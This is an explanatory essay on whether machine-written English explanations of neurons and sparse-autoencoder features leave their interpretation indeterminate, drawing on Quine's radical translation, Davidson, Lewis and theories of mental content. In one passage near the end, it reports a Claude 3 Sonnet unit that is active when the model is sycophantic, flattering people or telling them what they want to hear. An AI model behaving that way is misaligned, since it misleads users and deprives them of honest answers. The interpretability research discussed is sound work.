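# Whether machine-written explanations of neurons leave their interpretation indeterminate

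## Neurons, machine-written explanations and the problem of rival interpretations

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the details of that arithmetic automatically, so no engineer decides what a particular number inside the network is for. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find this out after training. Since 2023, its methods have included asking a language model to write a short English description of what a single number inside another network responds to, then scoring the description by how well it predicts that number.

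Two descriptions of a neuron can predict equally well and still disagree. W. V. Quine (1908–2000) raised a similar problem about language. He asked how a linguist could translate a wholly unknown language and concluded that rival translations might fit all the evidence, with no fact to make one of them right. Donald Davidson and David Lewis reworked the problem in the 1970s. They disagreed with Quine, and with each other, about what evidence an interpreter may use and how serious the remaining conflict between interpretations is. All three were writing about people, but much of what they argued about is relevant to neurons too.

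### Neurons, activations and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it computes a very large number of values. A neuron is a part of the model that produces one of these values for each token, called the neuron's activation on that token.

An imaginary neuron might have activations of 0.1, 6.2, 0.7, 0, 0.1 and 0 on the six tokens of "A rabbit crossed the road.", counting the full stop. It might reach 5.4 on "hare" in "The hare slept" and stay near zero throughout "The bus was late". After seeing its activations on a few hundred sentences like these, most people would write down something like "mentions of rabbits and hares". Researchers call a phrase of this kind an explanation of the neuron.

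*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early work on image networks suggested that single neurons stood for attributes such as red or a vertical edge. Researchers later found neurons that activate for several unrelated properties. This led to the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more items than it has neurons by giving each item its own direction, meaning a fixed weighting of many neurons. The directions would be nearly at right angles to one another, so they would interfere only a little.

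Researchers look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, which they train to take in the first network's activations at some layer and give the same activations back. The catch is in the middle, where nearly all of its values must be zero. If x is the list of activations for one token, the autoencoder in effect finds amounts f₁, f₂, … and directions d₁, d₂, … such that

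x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

with only a few of the amounts above zero for any one token. Each slot in this long list is a sparse-autoencoder feature. It behaves like a neuron in that it yields one number per token, and the word "unit" covers both.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) describes a 2024 study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues. The layer they studied has over 10,000 values per token. Their largest autoencoder rewrote these as the activations of 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One unit was especially active on passages mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it, and when the researchers increased its activation, the model kept writing about the bridge. The unit also responded to other bridges.

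The word "feature" is confusing because people use it both for something inside the network and for the thing in the world that it responds to. Williams and colleagues separate the two with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle is the internal item, such as a neuron or a direction, and the content is what it stands for, such as a bridge. A sparse-autoencoder feature is a vehicle. An explanation of it may be a proposal about its content or a more modest claim about what the feature correlates with.

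### Why models write the explanations

People used to interpret neurons by reading through examples. OpenAI argued in 2023 that inspection by hand would not scale, and used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. A person who spent five minutes on each neuron would need 25,600 hours, or about thirteen years of full-time work. At the same pace, the 34 million units in Claude 3 Sonnet's autoencoder would take about 1,400 years. A model interpreted those units too. Chalmers reports that just under half of them seemed interpretable, but adds that the result is harder to assess because Claude was the judge.

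The model that writes an explanation, called the explainer, typically works from a sample of texts marked with the unit's activations, much as a person would. OpenAI acknowledged that most of its explanations were poor, that some neurons might stand for concepts people have no words for, and that the explanations covered only what activates a neuron, not what the network does with the result. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on periods, which could be preparing the network to begin the next word with a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences.

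Someone who has only the activations cannot choose between those two accounts, because both predict the observed pattern of high activation on periods and low activation elsewhere. They are rival explanations because, as claims about what the neuron does, they cannot both be complete.

### Quine's linguist

Quine posed the human version of the puzzle, which he called radical translation, in the second chapter of *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist meets a speaker of a language she knows nothing about. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". She writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess and begins to test it. Once she has worked out which of his words mean yes and no, she can ask "Gavagai?" when other things come by. He says yes to a rabbit of another colour and no to an owl.

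The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains what this testing can establish. A sentence's stimulus meaning, in Quine's terms, is the whole set of stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it or dissent from it. Quine accepted that with enough trials the linguist can become confident that "Gavagai" and "Lo, a rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning. His difficulty was with what the word inside the sentence applies to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on its owner, and a rabbit stage, which is a brief slice of the rabbit's life. A speaker whose word applied to parts or stages would assent in the same scenes as one whose word applied to rabbits.

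These readings differ in how many things the word applies to. If there is one rabbit in a field, the word applies to one thing on the first reading, to many things if it means rabbit parts, and to a new thing every moment if it means rabbit stages.

To settle the question, the linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask in the native's language, "Is this gavagai the same as that one?" A yes would seem to rule out rabbit parts, since an ear is not a foot. Quine answered that she has assumed a translation of "is the same as". If the native's phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", a speaker of a parts language would also say yes. A similar adjustment keeps the translation as rabbit stages possible. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the objection, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard held that some compensating retranslation will always be available,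 however odd. The example is arguably more famous than persuasive, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the dispute open.

Besides his rabbit example, Quine had a more general argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* (2010) describes how it uses what he called a proxy function, which pairs every object with another, such as all of space and time outside it. Each name is then reinterpreted as standing for the partner, and each predicate as true of the partners of whatever it was true of before. The two changes cancel, so every sentence keeps its truth value. Quine thought this came close to a trivial proof that reference is indeterminate. He had nothing like a proof for his bolder claim that two good translations could differ over what whole sentences convey, and in some late works he called it a conjecture.

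The more modest claim about reference fits neurons more closely. An explanation interprets one part of a system, as a dictionary entry does, and a reader could in principle compensate for a strange explanation of one neuron with strange explanations of the neurons that depend on it. But it is much less clear that this would work in a network, where the connections can be examined, than that it would work for words.

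Quine still expected the linguist to write "rabbit", because it is best for her to treat the native as a sensible person much like herself, a policy philosophers call charity. He accepted this as a good practical reason for the translation and denied only that it makes the translation correct.

### Underdetermined, or indeterminate?

Evidence underdetermines a choice between two hypotheses when it leaves open which is right, though there may well be a fact that makes one of them right. The choice is indeterminate when there is no such fact. In a passage quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), Quine held that whether two expressions are alike in meaning has "no determinate answer, known or unknown", except so far as people's dispositions to speak settle it. By "or unknown", he meant that beyond those dispositions there is no answer for linguists to discover.

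The difference affects whether to run more experiments. Another experiment might be worth running if the two accounts of the period neuron are merely underdetermined, but if the choice between them is indeterminate, no further experiment will help us find out which account is true.

Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that Quine had shown only underdetermination, which is not peculiar to translation. Any body of data fits more than one theory, in physics as much as in linguistics, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees.

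In his *Replies* (1968), Quine accepted this parallel between physics and translation up to a point. Conflicting physical theories can each fit all possible observations of nature, and conflicting translation manuals can each fit all possible observations of verbal behaviour. A physicist answers theoretical questions from within a theory, just as a linguist reports what a native speaker said from within a manual. But Quine argued that the parallel fails because "theory in physics is an ultimate parameter". Nobody has a firmer standpoint than science from which to judge a physical theory, so people adopt the best one they have and take the facts to be as it describes them. A translation manual lacks this status because a linguist who has already accepted a theory of nature must still choose between manuals.

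The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the next step with two translators who accept the same theory of the world. One attributes that theory to the native. The other attributes to him a bizarre theory that fits the same observations but that neither translator believes. Both have matched every sentence about rabbits and rain correctly. Quine held that nothing in the physics they share favours either translator. Since he also held that the physical facts fix whatever facts there are, he concluded that there is no fact about which translator is right. Translation, he wrote, "withstands even … the whole truth about nature". Chomsky had missed the distinction rather than rejected it.

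This reply answers the charge of confusion, but it may not establish indeterminacy. For that, it needs the premise that the physical facts don't settle meaning, and Quine mostly showed that facts about assent and dissent don't settle it. One can accept everything he wrote about gavagai and still wonder why the state of the speaker's brain should be irrelevant. In the same *Replies*, Quine did describe a disposition to assent as a hypothetical state of the internal mechanism. But he also described his approach as a black-box model, and his arguments proceed from the box's inputs and outputs. Robert Kirk raised the related objection that the argument from rival theories either borrows its conclusion from the gavagai argument or fails to get from underdetermination to indeterminacy.

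When this dispute was about human speakers, nobody could examine much of what happened inside them. Researchers can inspect a neural network's internal workings directly, so it matters a good deal which facts an interpreter may use.

### What the interpreter may look at

Davidson introduced the name "radical interpretation" in 1973. His interpreter wants a theory that gives, for every sentence of the speaker's language, the condition under which it is true. For example, "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. The theory must derive these conditions for indefinitely many sentences from a finite stock of rules. Her evidence is still behaviour, but Davidson, unlike Quine, lets her recognise from it that the speaker holds a certain sentence true at a certain time and place. A typical piece of evidence is that he holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him. She does not yet know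 what he means or what he believes, and she has to work out both together, since whether he holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what he believes.

Davidson agreed that more than one theory would fit the evidence, but this didn't trouble him. Temperature is no less real because we can give it in either Fahrenheit or centigrade. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson differed from Quine in holding that the theories that fit are different ways of capturing the same facts about meaning. If some seemingly rival explanations of a neuron are related as the two temperature scales are, they don't conflict, and there is no reason to look for a single correct one among them.

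Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter much more information. The interpreter starts with P, the complete truth about a man called Karl as a physical system. P includes his movements, the light and sound that reach him, every particle and field in his body, his physical history, and the facts about what causes what and what would have happened in other circumstances. The interpreter must work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences from P. Lewis was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?" He used the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise that question and did not intend a method anyone could follow. He presupposed that two Karls exactly alike in P could not differ in what they believe or mean, so nothing else could settle a question that P leaves open. Davidson's problem is then part of Lewis's, and Lewis suspected that this part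 might be badly indeterminate on its own even if the full problem has a fairly definite solution.

Lewis also sorted the kinds of indeterminacy by how much they should worry anyone. He thought it hopeless to deny the gavagai kind, in which the truth conditions of whole sentences leave the meanings of their parts unsettled. He accepted that no interpretation will satisfy every constraint perfectly, and that different compromises may be equally good. But he did not accept that two interpretations could each fit all the constraints perfectly and still disagree about Karl's beliefs, desires or truth conditions. If someone proved that to him, he wrote, he would conclude that some constraint was still missing. He introduced this view with the word "credo", and it is a statement of confidence that no example could refute.

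Lewis's closest example to a neuron is a pocket calculator, which he discusses in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983). A hardware state of the Texas Instruments 58C amounts to having the number 6099241494 stored in register 17. The state has that interpretation because of its causal role in the way the machine works. In a calculator with a manufacturing defect, the same state might play a different role. Lewis held that it would still mean what it means in the 58C generally, because the best scheme of interpretation is the one that does best across the whole kind. If several schemes tie for best and conflict, the interpretation is indeterminate to that extent.

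Chalmers places current work on AI in this line. He describes Davidson's project as interpretation from behaviour and Lewis's as interpretation from physical facts, and adds a third kind, computational interpretation. It starts from the computational facts about a system, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. For a neural network, the computational facts are its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. (The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how each layer's values depend on those of the layer before.) The interpreter tries to work out from these facts what the system believes and wants or, for readers who find those words too strong, what models and goals it has. Lewis called his own problem unreal because nobody could ever have P. Chalmers points out that interpreting an AI system is more of a real-life task, since near-full knowledge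 of the algorithmic facts is within reach.

He wants to interpret more than single neurons. He distinguishes finding the concepts active in a system from finding its attitudes to whole propositions. Finding the concepts is not enough, because *kill* and *humans* may both be active in a system that represents "Don't kill humans". An explanation of a single neuron can at most add to the list of active concepts.

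### The linguist and the explainer

The explainer resembles the linguist in some ways. Each has a record of responses to a limited range of circumstances and must state in a familiar language what the responses are responses to. Each also starts with a bias toward certain readings. The linguist will think of "rabbit" long before "undetached rabbit part", and an explainer trained on human writing will presumably use categories that human writers use.

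A researcher explaining a neuron has far better access to evidence than Quine's linguist. The linguist has to guess what the native would have said if the light had been worse or the rabbit further away. The researcher can change one word of a text, rerun the network from exactly the same starting state, and read the activation to several decimal places. She can do this thousands of times without earlier trials affecting later ones. She can also set the activation herself and watch what follows, which is how Templeton and colleagues learned what turning up the bridge unit does. The same method could help decide between the two accounts of the period neuron. If the neuron feeds a count of sentences, changing its activation should disturb whatever depends on that count. The evidence given to OpenAI's explainer did not settle the question, but it was only part of the evidence available.

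Even this access has limits. Nobody can run a model on every possible text, and having a complete list of its weights falls far short of understanding them. Chalmers notes that on the most popular theories of content, what a state is about depends partly on the system's surroundings, which a list of weights doesn't include.

In another respect the explainer is worse off than the linguist, because a neuron is not a speaker. It does not assent when its activation on "rabbit" is 6.2 or dissent when its activation on "bus" is zero. It holds no sentence true, so a single neuron provides no counterpart to the evidence that Davidson allowed his interpreter. Nobody can ask it the question about the ear and the foot either, whereas the linguist can at least ask a speaker, even if the translation of the reply is open to dispute.

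It is also harder to say when a neuron's activation is a mistake. If the native says "Gavagai" at a hare in bad light, the linguist can reasonably suppose that he took it for a rabbit. When the Golden Gate Bridge unit is active on some other bridge, there are at least two possible explanations. The unit may stand for the Golden Gate Bridge and have misfired, or it may have stood for something broader all along. Lewis dealt with the defective calculator by looking at others of its make, which helps only if there are others. He allowed that human brains might differ so much in their wiring that Karl's kind would contain only Karl and the ways he might have been, and a network trained only once could easily be in the same position.

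Quine claimed that translation would remain open even when all the facts about nature were known. Full access to a network's internals does not refute him, but it makes his claim unusually testable, or at least unusually hard to dismiss, because a researcher can come closer to having all the facts about one small network than any linguist ever will about a language. Suppose an explainer offers two accounts of the period neuron that predict its activations equally well. Can any score based on such predictions distinguish them? And if they remain tied after every text and every intervention that anyone can devise, is there a fact about the neuron that makes one of them right?

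## Stating what an explanation claims about a neuron

Before anyone can score an explanation against a rival, it has to make a definite claim, and most English labels don't. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, use the example of a neuron with the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003". The phrase has no verb, and a reader can complete it in at least four ways:

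- The activation claim: the neuron activates on every text that mentions one of those years and on no other text.
- The trigger claim: the mention of one of those years is what makes the neuron activate.
- The effect claim: the neuron's activation makes the network act on the year, for example when it has to name the year that comes next.
- The content claim: the neuron stands for those years.

Each of these calls for different evidence, and a neuron can satisfy one of them without satisfying the others.

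### From activation to content

Huang and colleagues give the activation claim a formal version. A language model deals only in strings of characters, so they treat the meaning of an explanation E as a set of strings, ⟦E⟧. Let Q be the list of test inputs and a(q) the neuron's activation on the input q. The claim that E explains the neuron is then:

for every q in Q, a(q) > 0 if and only if q is in ⟦E⟧.

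For the year label, ⟦E⟧ contains "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", but also "the year before 2002" and infinitely many other descriptions, so an experimenter can test only a finite sample. The toy version of Q contains the four years, "pizza" and "$5.75". The explanation fails if the neuron's activation is zero on "2001" or above zero on "pizza".

Few explanations are likely to meet this standard without exceptions, so Huang and colleagues then measure how often an explanation is wrong. The cut-off at zero is also part of the claim. The imaginary rabbit neuron had an activation of 0.7 on "crossed" and 0.1 on "road", so "mentions of rabbits and hares" is false of it by this definition. A cut-off of 1 would avoid this problem, but whoever proposes the label should then state the cut-off.

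The trigger claim adds that the years cause the activation. Suppose that every test text with a year from 2000 to 2003 is a copyright notice, and that no other test text is one. A neuron that responds to the copyright symbol would satisfy the activation claim on those texts, but the trigger claim would be false, because changing "2001" to "1987" while keeping the symbol would not change the neuron's activation. The two claims differ less as Q grows. A list of every possible text would include the edited notice, so the activation claim would fail too.

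Huang and colleagues also define a version of the effect claim. They take a task that depends on the year and that the network always gets right, such as completing "The year after Y is". They run the network on the sentence about 2023 but set the neuron to the value it takes in the sentence about 2000. If the effect claim is true, the network should now output 2001. A neuron can pass the activation test and fail this one, because a network may encode information that no later part of it uses. Two neurons with the same explanation may also have different functions. In their example, both have the explanation "numerical values", but one in an early layer detects a number and one in a middle layer compares two numbers.

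An activation can be an error only under the content claim. If the year neuron activates on "1999", the activation claim is false, but someone who holds the content claim can call this a misfire, just as they can when the Golden Gate Bridge unit activates on other bridges. This makes the content claim harder to refute, and perhaps too easy to defend.

Researchers don't always distinguish these claims. Huang and colleagues first describe an explanation as a claim that a neuron represents a concept, which sounds like the content claim, but they then test the activation and effect claims.

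### How vague wording multiplies the rivals

Even when a reader knows which kind of claim a label makes, its wording may not pick out one set of texts. One explanation in OpenAI's collection is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". This could mean that the neuron responds to all such punctuation, with periods as the typical case, or only to periods, so a reader can't tell whether it should activate on a question mark. Huang and colleagues point out that many labels name a general category and then a part of it, without specifying what to expect from the rest of the category. Another of their examples, "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", is arguably worse. "Mostly" describes a proportion, so the label does not define a set at all, and "the 2000s" could be a decade or a century.

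More than 30% of the explanations in the collection contain the phrase "related to", which would be over 90,000. A label with similar wording, "mentions of pizza and related food items", might cover all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. "Words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'" might mean words that begin with those two letters, or it might also include other negative prefixes such as "un" and "non".

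"Years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003 themselves. (Huang and colleagues include them, and note that English usage varies.) It may cover only numerals, or also phrases like "the year before 2002". These two choices give four possible sets of texts. With four kinds of claim for each set, somebody could mean any of sixteen explanations by the same five words.

This kind of rivalry is much less troubling than the kind that interested Quine, because people can end it by deciding what the label will mean. Two people could usually settle it in a short conversation. Huang and colleagues could not do this with the explainer. One can ask a language model what it meant by "specifically", but its answer is new text and may have little to do with whatever produced the label.

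For their own tests, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list twenty words or phrases that fit each label. GPT-3.5 also judged whether the texts that activated the neuron fell under the label, and the researchers threw out ambiguous sentences. This is a sensible method, but it means that GPT-3.5's reading of each label largely determined which claim they were testing.

### Would a formal language help?

Huang and colleagues suggest that it may be better to write explanations in a formalism that already has exact rules, such as a programming language, than in English. One could define a restricted English with fixed rules for words like "specifically", but readers would need training to understand it. They had already done something similar for labels about spelling, using a small pattern-matching program to determine which strings fit a label.

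A regular expression, the notation programmers use for searching text, is an attractive way to explain the year neuron. The pattern 200[0-3] matches a 2, two zeros and then any digit from 0 to 3. It includes both end years and doesn't count "the year before 2002" as a mention of 2001. It also matches part of the telephone number 5520017. The pattern's author may not have wanted that, but anyone can discover it by running the pattern.

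The proposal is less convincing for a label like "sadness". A program that decides whether a text is sad could be a long list of words, but it would get many texts wrong. It could instead contain a language model, but then the program would contain the same vagueness as the label. So the formal language helps most with labels that were already nearly exact.

An explanation written as a program returns true or false for each string, so it specifies exactly which texts it covers. It still leaves open whether the neuron merely activates on those texts, affects how the network uses them, or represents something they mention. Infinitely many programs also give the same answer for every string, so writing explanations as code doesn't rule out rival explanations that agree about every text.

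It would take less work to keep the explanation in English, state what kind of claim it makes, and specify whether a few borderline cases count. The year label could become "activates on the numerals 2000 to 2003, both included, but not on phrases such as 'the year before 2002'". This is clumsier than the five-word label, but it leaves only one of the sixteen readings and requires no new notation.

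### Rivals with the same extension

Two precisely worded labels can still apply to the same texts. The set of inputs a label is true of is called its extension. For example, "the years 2000 to 2003" has the same extension as "Bill Clinton's last full year as president and George W. Bush's first three". Whether these labels are rival explanations depends on what kind of claim they make.

The formal definition uses an explanation E only through the set ⟦E⟧. If ⟦E₁⟧ = ⟦E₂⟧, then E₁ and E₂ impose the same condition on a(q) for every q, whatever texts Q contains. They are therefore the same activation claim in different words, like one temperature given on Davidson's two scales. Most people would choose the shorter label because it is easier to read.

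Two labels can also agree on every tested text but differ in extension. On the toy list of four years, "pizza" and "$5.75", the label "four-digit numbers" scores the same as "years between 2000 and 2003". Adding "1987" to the list would distinguish them.

Two labels that apply to exactly the same things can still conflict if they are read as claims about what triggers a neuron. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* discusses two stock examples of properties that occur together. In the first, every creature with a heart is assumed to have a kidney too. Hearts and kidneys do different things, so a process could still respond to one and not the other. The second example is having three sides and having three angles. It is hard to see how a process could respond to only one of these, and on one common view of properties, that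 would make them a single property with two descriptions.

The year labels seem closer to the example of hearts and kidneys, where two descriptions fit the same animals but mean different things. If the neuron takes its input directly from the numerals, "2000 to 2003" fits better as a claim about what triggers it. If its input comes from an earlier part of the network that connects "2001" with Bush, the presidential label may describe the trigger better. The neuron's activations could be the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to look at the connections to tell which label is better.

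Claims about a neuron's effects can also distinguish between the labels. If changing the neuron's activation alters how the network completes "The year after 2001 is" but not "The president in 2001 was", the first label describes the neuron's effect better than the second.

The labels "the year 2000" and "Clinton's last full year in office" make different claims about what a neuron stands for, but no activation record can decide between them. Even a record that covered every possible text would fit both perfectly. One could avoid the problem by saying that a neuron stands for something whenever it has the right extension. But then a neuron that stood for the year 2000 would also stand for Clinton's last full year in office, even in a network that had never processed a word about Clinton.

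### What the frog's detector stands for

Philosophers have had a version of this argument about frogs. A frog snaps its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving, and some state of its visual system triggers the snap. The current version of *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) surveys the main candidates for what that state stands for: a fly, a small dark moving thing, or frog food. Fodor supposed, for the sake of argument, that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark, moving things and vice versa, in which case every snap fits both descriptions.

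The candidates differ in what counts as a mistake. When the frog snaps at a pellet flicked past it, its visual state is wrong if that state stands for flies or for food, but correct if it stands for small dark moving things, even though the frog gets nothing to eat.

The general difficulty is called the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces it to a 1984 paper by Fodor. Suppose that a brain state stands for whatever causes it, and that a certain state in someone's brain is caused by dogs but also by a fox in poor light. The state then stands for "dog or fox", so the theory can't say that the person mistook the fox for a dog. The same happens with every apparent error, because whatever caused it becomes part of what the state stands for. In the same way, a year neuron that activates on "1999" would stand for "2000 to 2003,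 or 1999".

Fred Dretske's 1981 theory relied on information. A state carries the information that a fly is present if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability that a fly is present is 1. Chalmers notes that researchers commonly interpret units using a looser version of this idea, in which they find what typically activates a unit and conclude that the unit represents it. One objection is that information in Dretske's sense can't be false, since a state that guarantees a fly never occurs without one. Such information also doesn't distinguish between things that always occur together. In Fodor's imagined surroundings, a state that guarantees a fly also guarantees a small dark moving thing.

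Fodor's solution was that the dog state stands for dogs because its other causes depend on them. Foxes cause the state only because dogs do, but dogs would cause it even if foxes did not. Adams and Aizawa objected that a microelectrode could produce the same brain state whether or not dogs do. Interpretability researchers routinely set activations by hand, so the objection is less far-fetched for artificial neurons than for human brains. Any neuron they can reach has at least one cause that does not depend on texts. Fodor could exclude such causes, but he would need a reason that does not already assume what the neuron stands for.

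#### Evolved and trained functions

Dretske later revised his theory to say that a state stands for what it has the function of indicating. A state can fail to perform its function, just as a damaged heart can fail to pump. He illustrated a difficulty for this theory using bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them toward magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upward to their deaths. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate places without oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. Evolution favoured the magnets for doing both, since they indicated places without oxygen by indicating north.

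He also considered functions that an individual acquires by learning, which are the closest parallel to a trained network. Fodor objected with the case of a student who has learned to recognise dogs and sees a fox immediately after the last lesson. We want to say that the student is in error when the fox produces the dog state. But the same fox would have produced the same state just before the lesson ended, so we could equally conclude that the student learned to recognise "dog or fox". We can't rule this out by appealing to the teacher's intention to teach the student about dogs, because that intention already has content, and the theory is meant to explain where content comes from.

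Fodor also complained that no clear line separates learning from having learned. This complaint loses much of its force when engineers train a network and then fix its weights, because the line is then clear. The case of the fox keeps its force, because a neuron that activates on "1999" just after training would also have done so just before training ended, and training scores the network's output, not this neuron. Even if a theory could appeal to the engineers' intentions, those intentions wouldn't settle the matter, because the engineers had no plans for this neuron.

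Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that language models are usually pre-trained on a large body of text and then tuned, with a different objective at each stage. If training gives a neuron its function, it is unclear which stage determines that function when the two conflict.

Karen Neander tied function more closely to causes. The frog's visual system responds to a certain look, and evolution favoured this response because things with that look were often food. The system is not sensitive to nutrition itself, so evolution cannot have selected it for that sensitivity. On her view, the state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has not misrepresented anything, which some people find hard to accept. Frogs can still make errors, as when those with certain brain injuries try to catch an experimenter's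 hand or even their own limbs. Ganson argues that we see distance partly through cues that are only statistically connected to it, and that Neander's theory does not allow for this.

#### Use

In Ruth Millikan's theory, what a state stands for depends on the part of the system that uses it. The frog's prey-catching system survived because it fed frogs, and normally it could do this only if food was present when the visual state occurred. The state therefore stands for frog food, and the response to the pellet is an error.

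Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary creatures, the kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state stands for the absence of snorf. Yet the kimu may never have met a snorf, and if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join the crowd. Millikan accepted this consequence and replied that what a state represents need not be what causes it.

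Neander's and Millikan's theories would probably also differ on what the year neuron represents. Neander's approach favours whatever the neuron is causally sensitive to, which may be only four numerals. Under an approach like Millikan's, the answer would depend on how later layers use the neuron's activation and what had to be true of the texts for that use to improve the network's predictions in training. If the improvement came from predicting references to Bush's first years in office, the neuron might stand for those years, even though only numerals activate it.

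#### No agreed answer

Philosophers disagree about how well these theories deal with the frog. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists over a dozen attempts to solve the problem and reports a consensus that none is convincing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more favorable account of the leading theories, though it notes that their success is debated. Neander and Millikan each seem to give the frog's state a definite content, but they give it different contents, so a person who wants to know what the state stands for must first choose a theory.

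Bergman proposed in 2021 that we accept the indeterminacy in the frog's case. He considered it mild, closer to vagueness than to more radical kinds of indeterminacy, and saw good reasons to think it does not extend to human beliefs and desires. His view would also explain why philosophers who agree on all the facts about frogs keep disagreeing about the content. The view seems at least as plausible for a single neuron as for a frog. If it holds for the year neuron, the content claim may have no determinate truth value even when the trigger and effect claims do.

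### Criteria for language models

Chalmers says it is widely believed that neither information nor use is enough for a complete theory of content. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for abstract concepts but often leaves many indeterminacies. Theories increasingly combine the two.

Harding proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations in a language model represents a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property on some input. She describes these criteria as building blocks for a theory and does not offer them as a definition.

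The third criterion is meant to help explain failures. In Harding's example, a model that judges grammar wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an internal state can misrepresent a word. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to a small network that checks whether inputs match, for example whether two pictured faces have the same expression. Sometimes the part of the network that tracks sameness is in its "same" state when the inputs differ, and the network gives the wrong output. It is natural to call this state a misrepresentation because it seems to explain the wrong output.

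Whether a response is an error can depend on what the interpreter assumes. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a brain area that responds both to faces and to objects that merely look like faces. The correlation alone is no reason to call either response a mistake. But if the interpreter assumes that faces are what matters to the animal, the response to the objects counts as a mistake.

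Chalmers regards the possibility of misrepresentation as a condition that a good theory of content must meet, not as something that helps determine content. The frog example supports this view, since all three candidate contents allow for some error. Harding's set-up assigns each input a label for the property under test, such as "noun" or "verb". If two properties always occur together, each input gets the same label whichever property is tested, so a test that relies on those labels cannot favour one property over the other.

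*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) sets conditions that exclude more candidates. The conditions do not include misrepresentation, but they require a state to play a causal role in the system's behaviour toward the thing it represents. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink that was available where it was printed, but it does not represent ink, because someone who uses the map to find a street does nothing related to ink. By the same reasoning, the presidential label is excluded if the year neuron plays no part in the network's behaviour toward presidents. If the neuron contributes to answers about both dates and presidents, both labels remain.

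A label can also correctly describe when a unit is active but name something the unit doesn't stand for. In the study of Claude 3 Sonnet, one autoencoder unit was active when the model was being sycophantic, flattering people or telling them what they wanted to hear. Chalmers observes that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, just as many people flatter others without thinking of themselves as doing so. The unit may mark a disposition or a character trait. The concept may also be active, for instance if the model has the explicit goal of being sycophantic, but Chalmers does not think the results make this clear. If the unit only marks a disposition, "sycophancy" accurately describes when it is active but misdescribes its content.

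## Scoring an explanation by simulation, and when rivals tie

The activation claim is the easiest of the four to test, because anyone who can run the network can record the neuron's activations. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI study that covered every neuron in GPT-2, introduced the best-known test. A language model, called the simulator, used each explanation to predict the neuron's activations. The closer the predictions were to the actual activations, the higher the explanation scored.

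### How simulation scoring works

The network they studied was GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. They first ran it on tens of thousands of excerpts from its training text and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. (Accounts of the number differ. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, give 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, while Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give 50,000.) They then took four steps for each neuron:

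1. They picked out the excerpts with the neuron's highest activations.
2. They showed GPT-4, the explainer, some of these excerpts as a list of tokens with an activation beside each, and it wrote a short label.
3. They gave the label to GPT-4 again, now as the simulator, with new excerpts and no activations. For each token, it assigned a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10. If it gave 0 a probability of 20%, 8 a probability of 30% and 10 a probability of 50%, its prediction was the weighted average, 7.4.
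4. They calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The new excerpts were usually five with very high activations and five chosen at random. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which used nearly the same protocol on sparse-autoencoder features, explains that the high-activation excerpts were included because most units activate so rarely that ten random excerpts, which contain only 640 tokens, would probably include no strong activation.

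If aₜ is the actual activation on token t, sₜ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all the tokens in all ten excerpts, the score is:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(sₜ − s̄)²]

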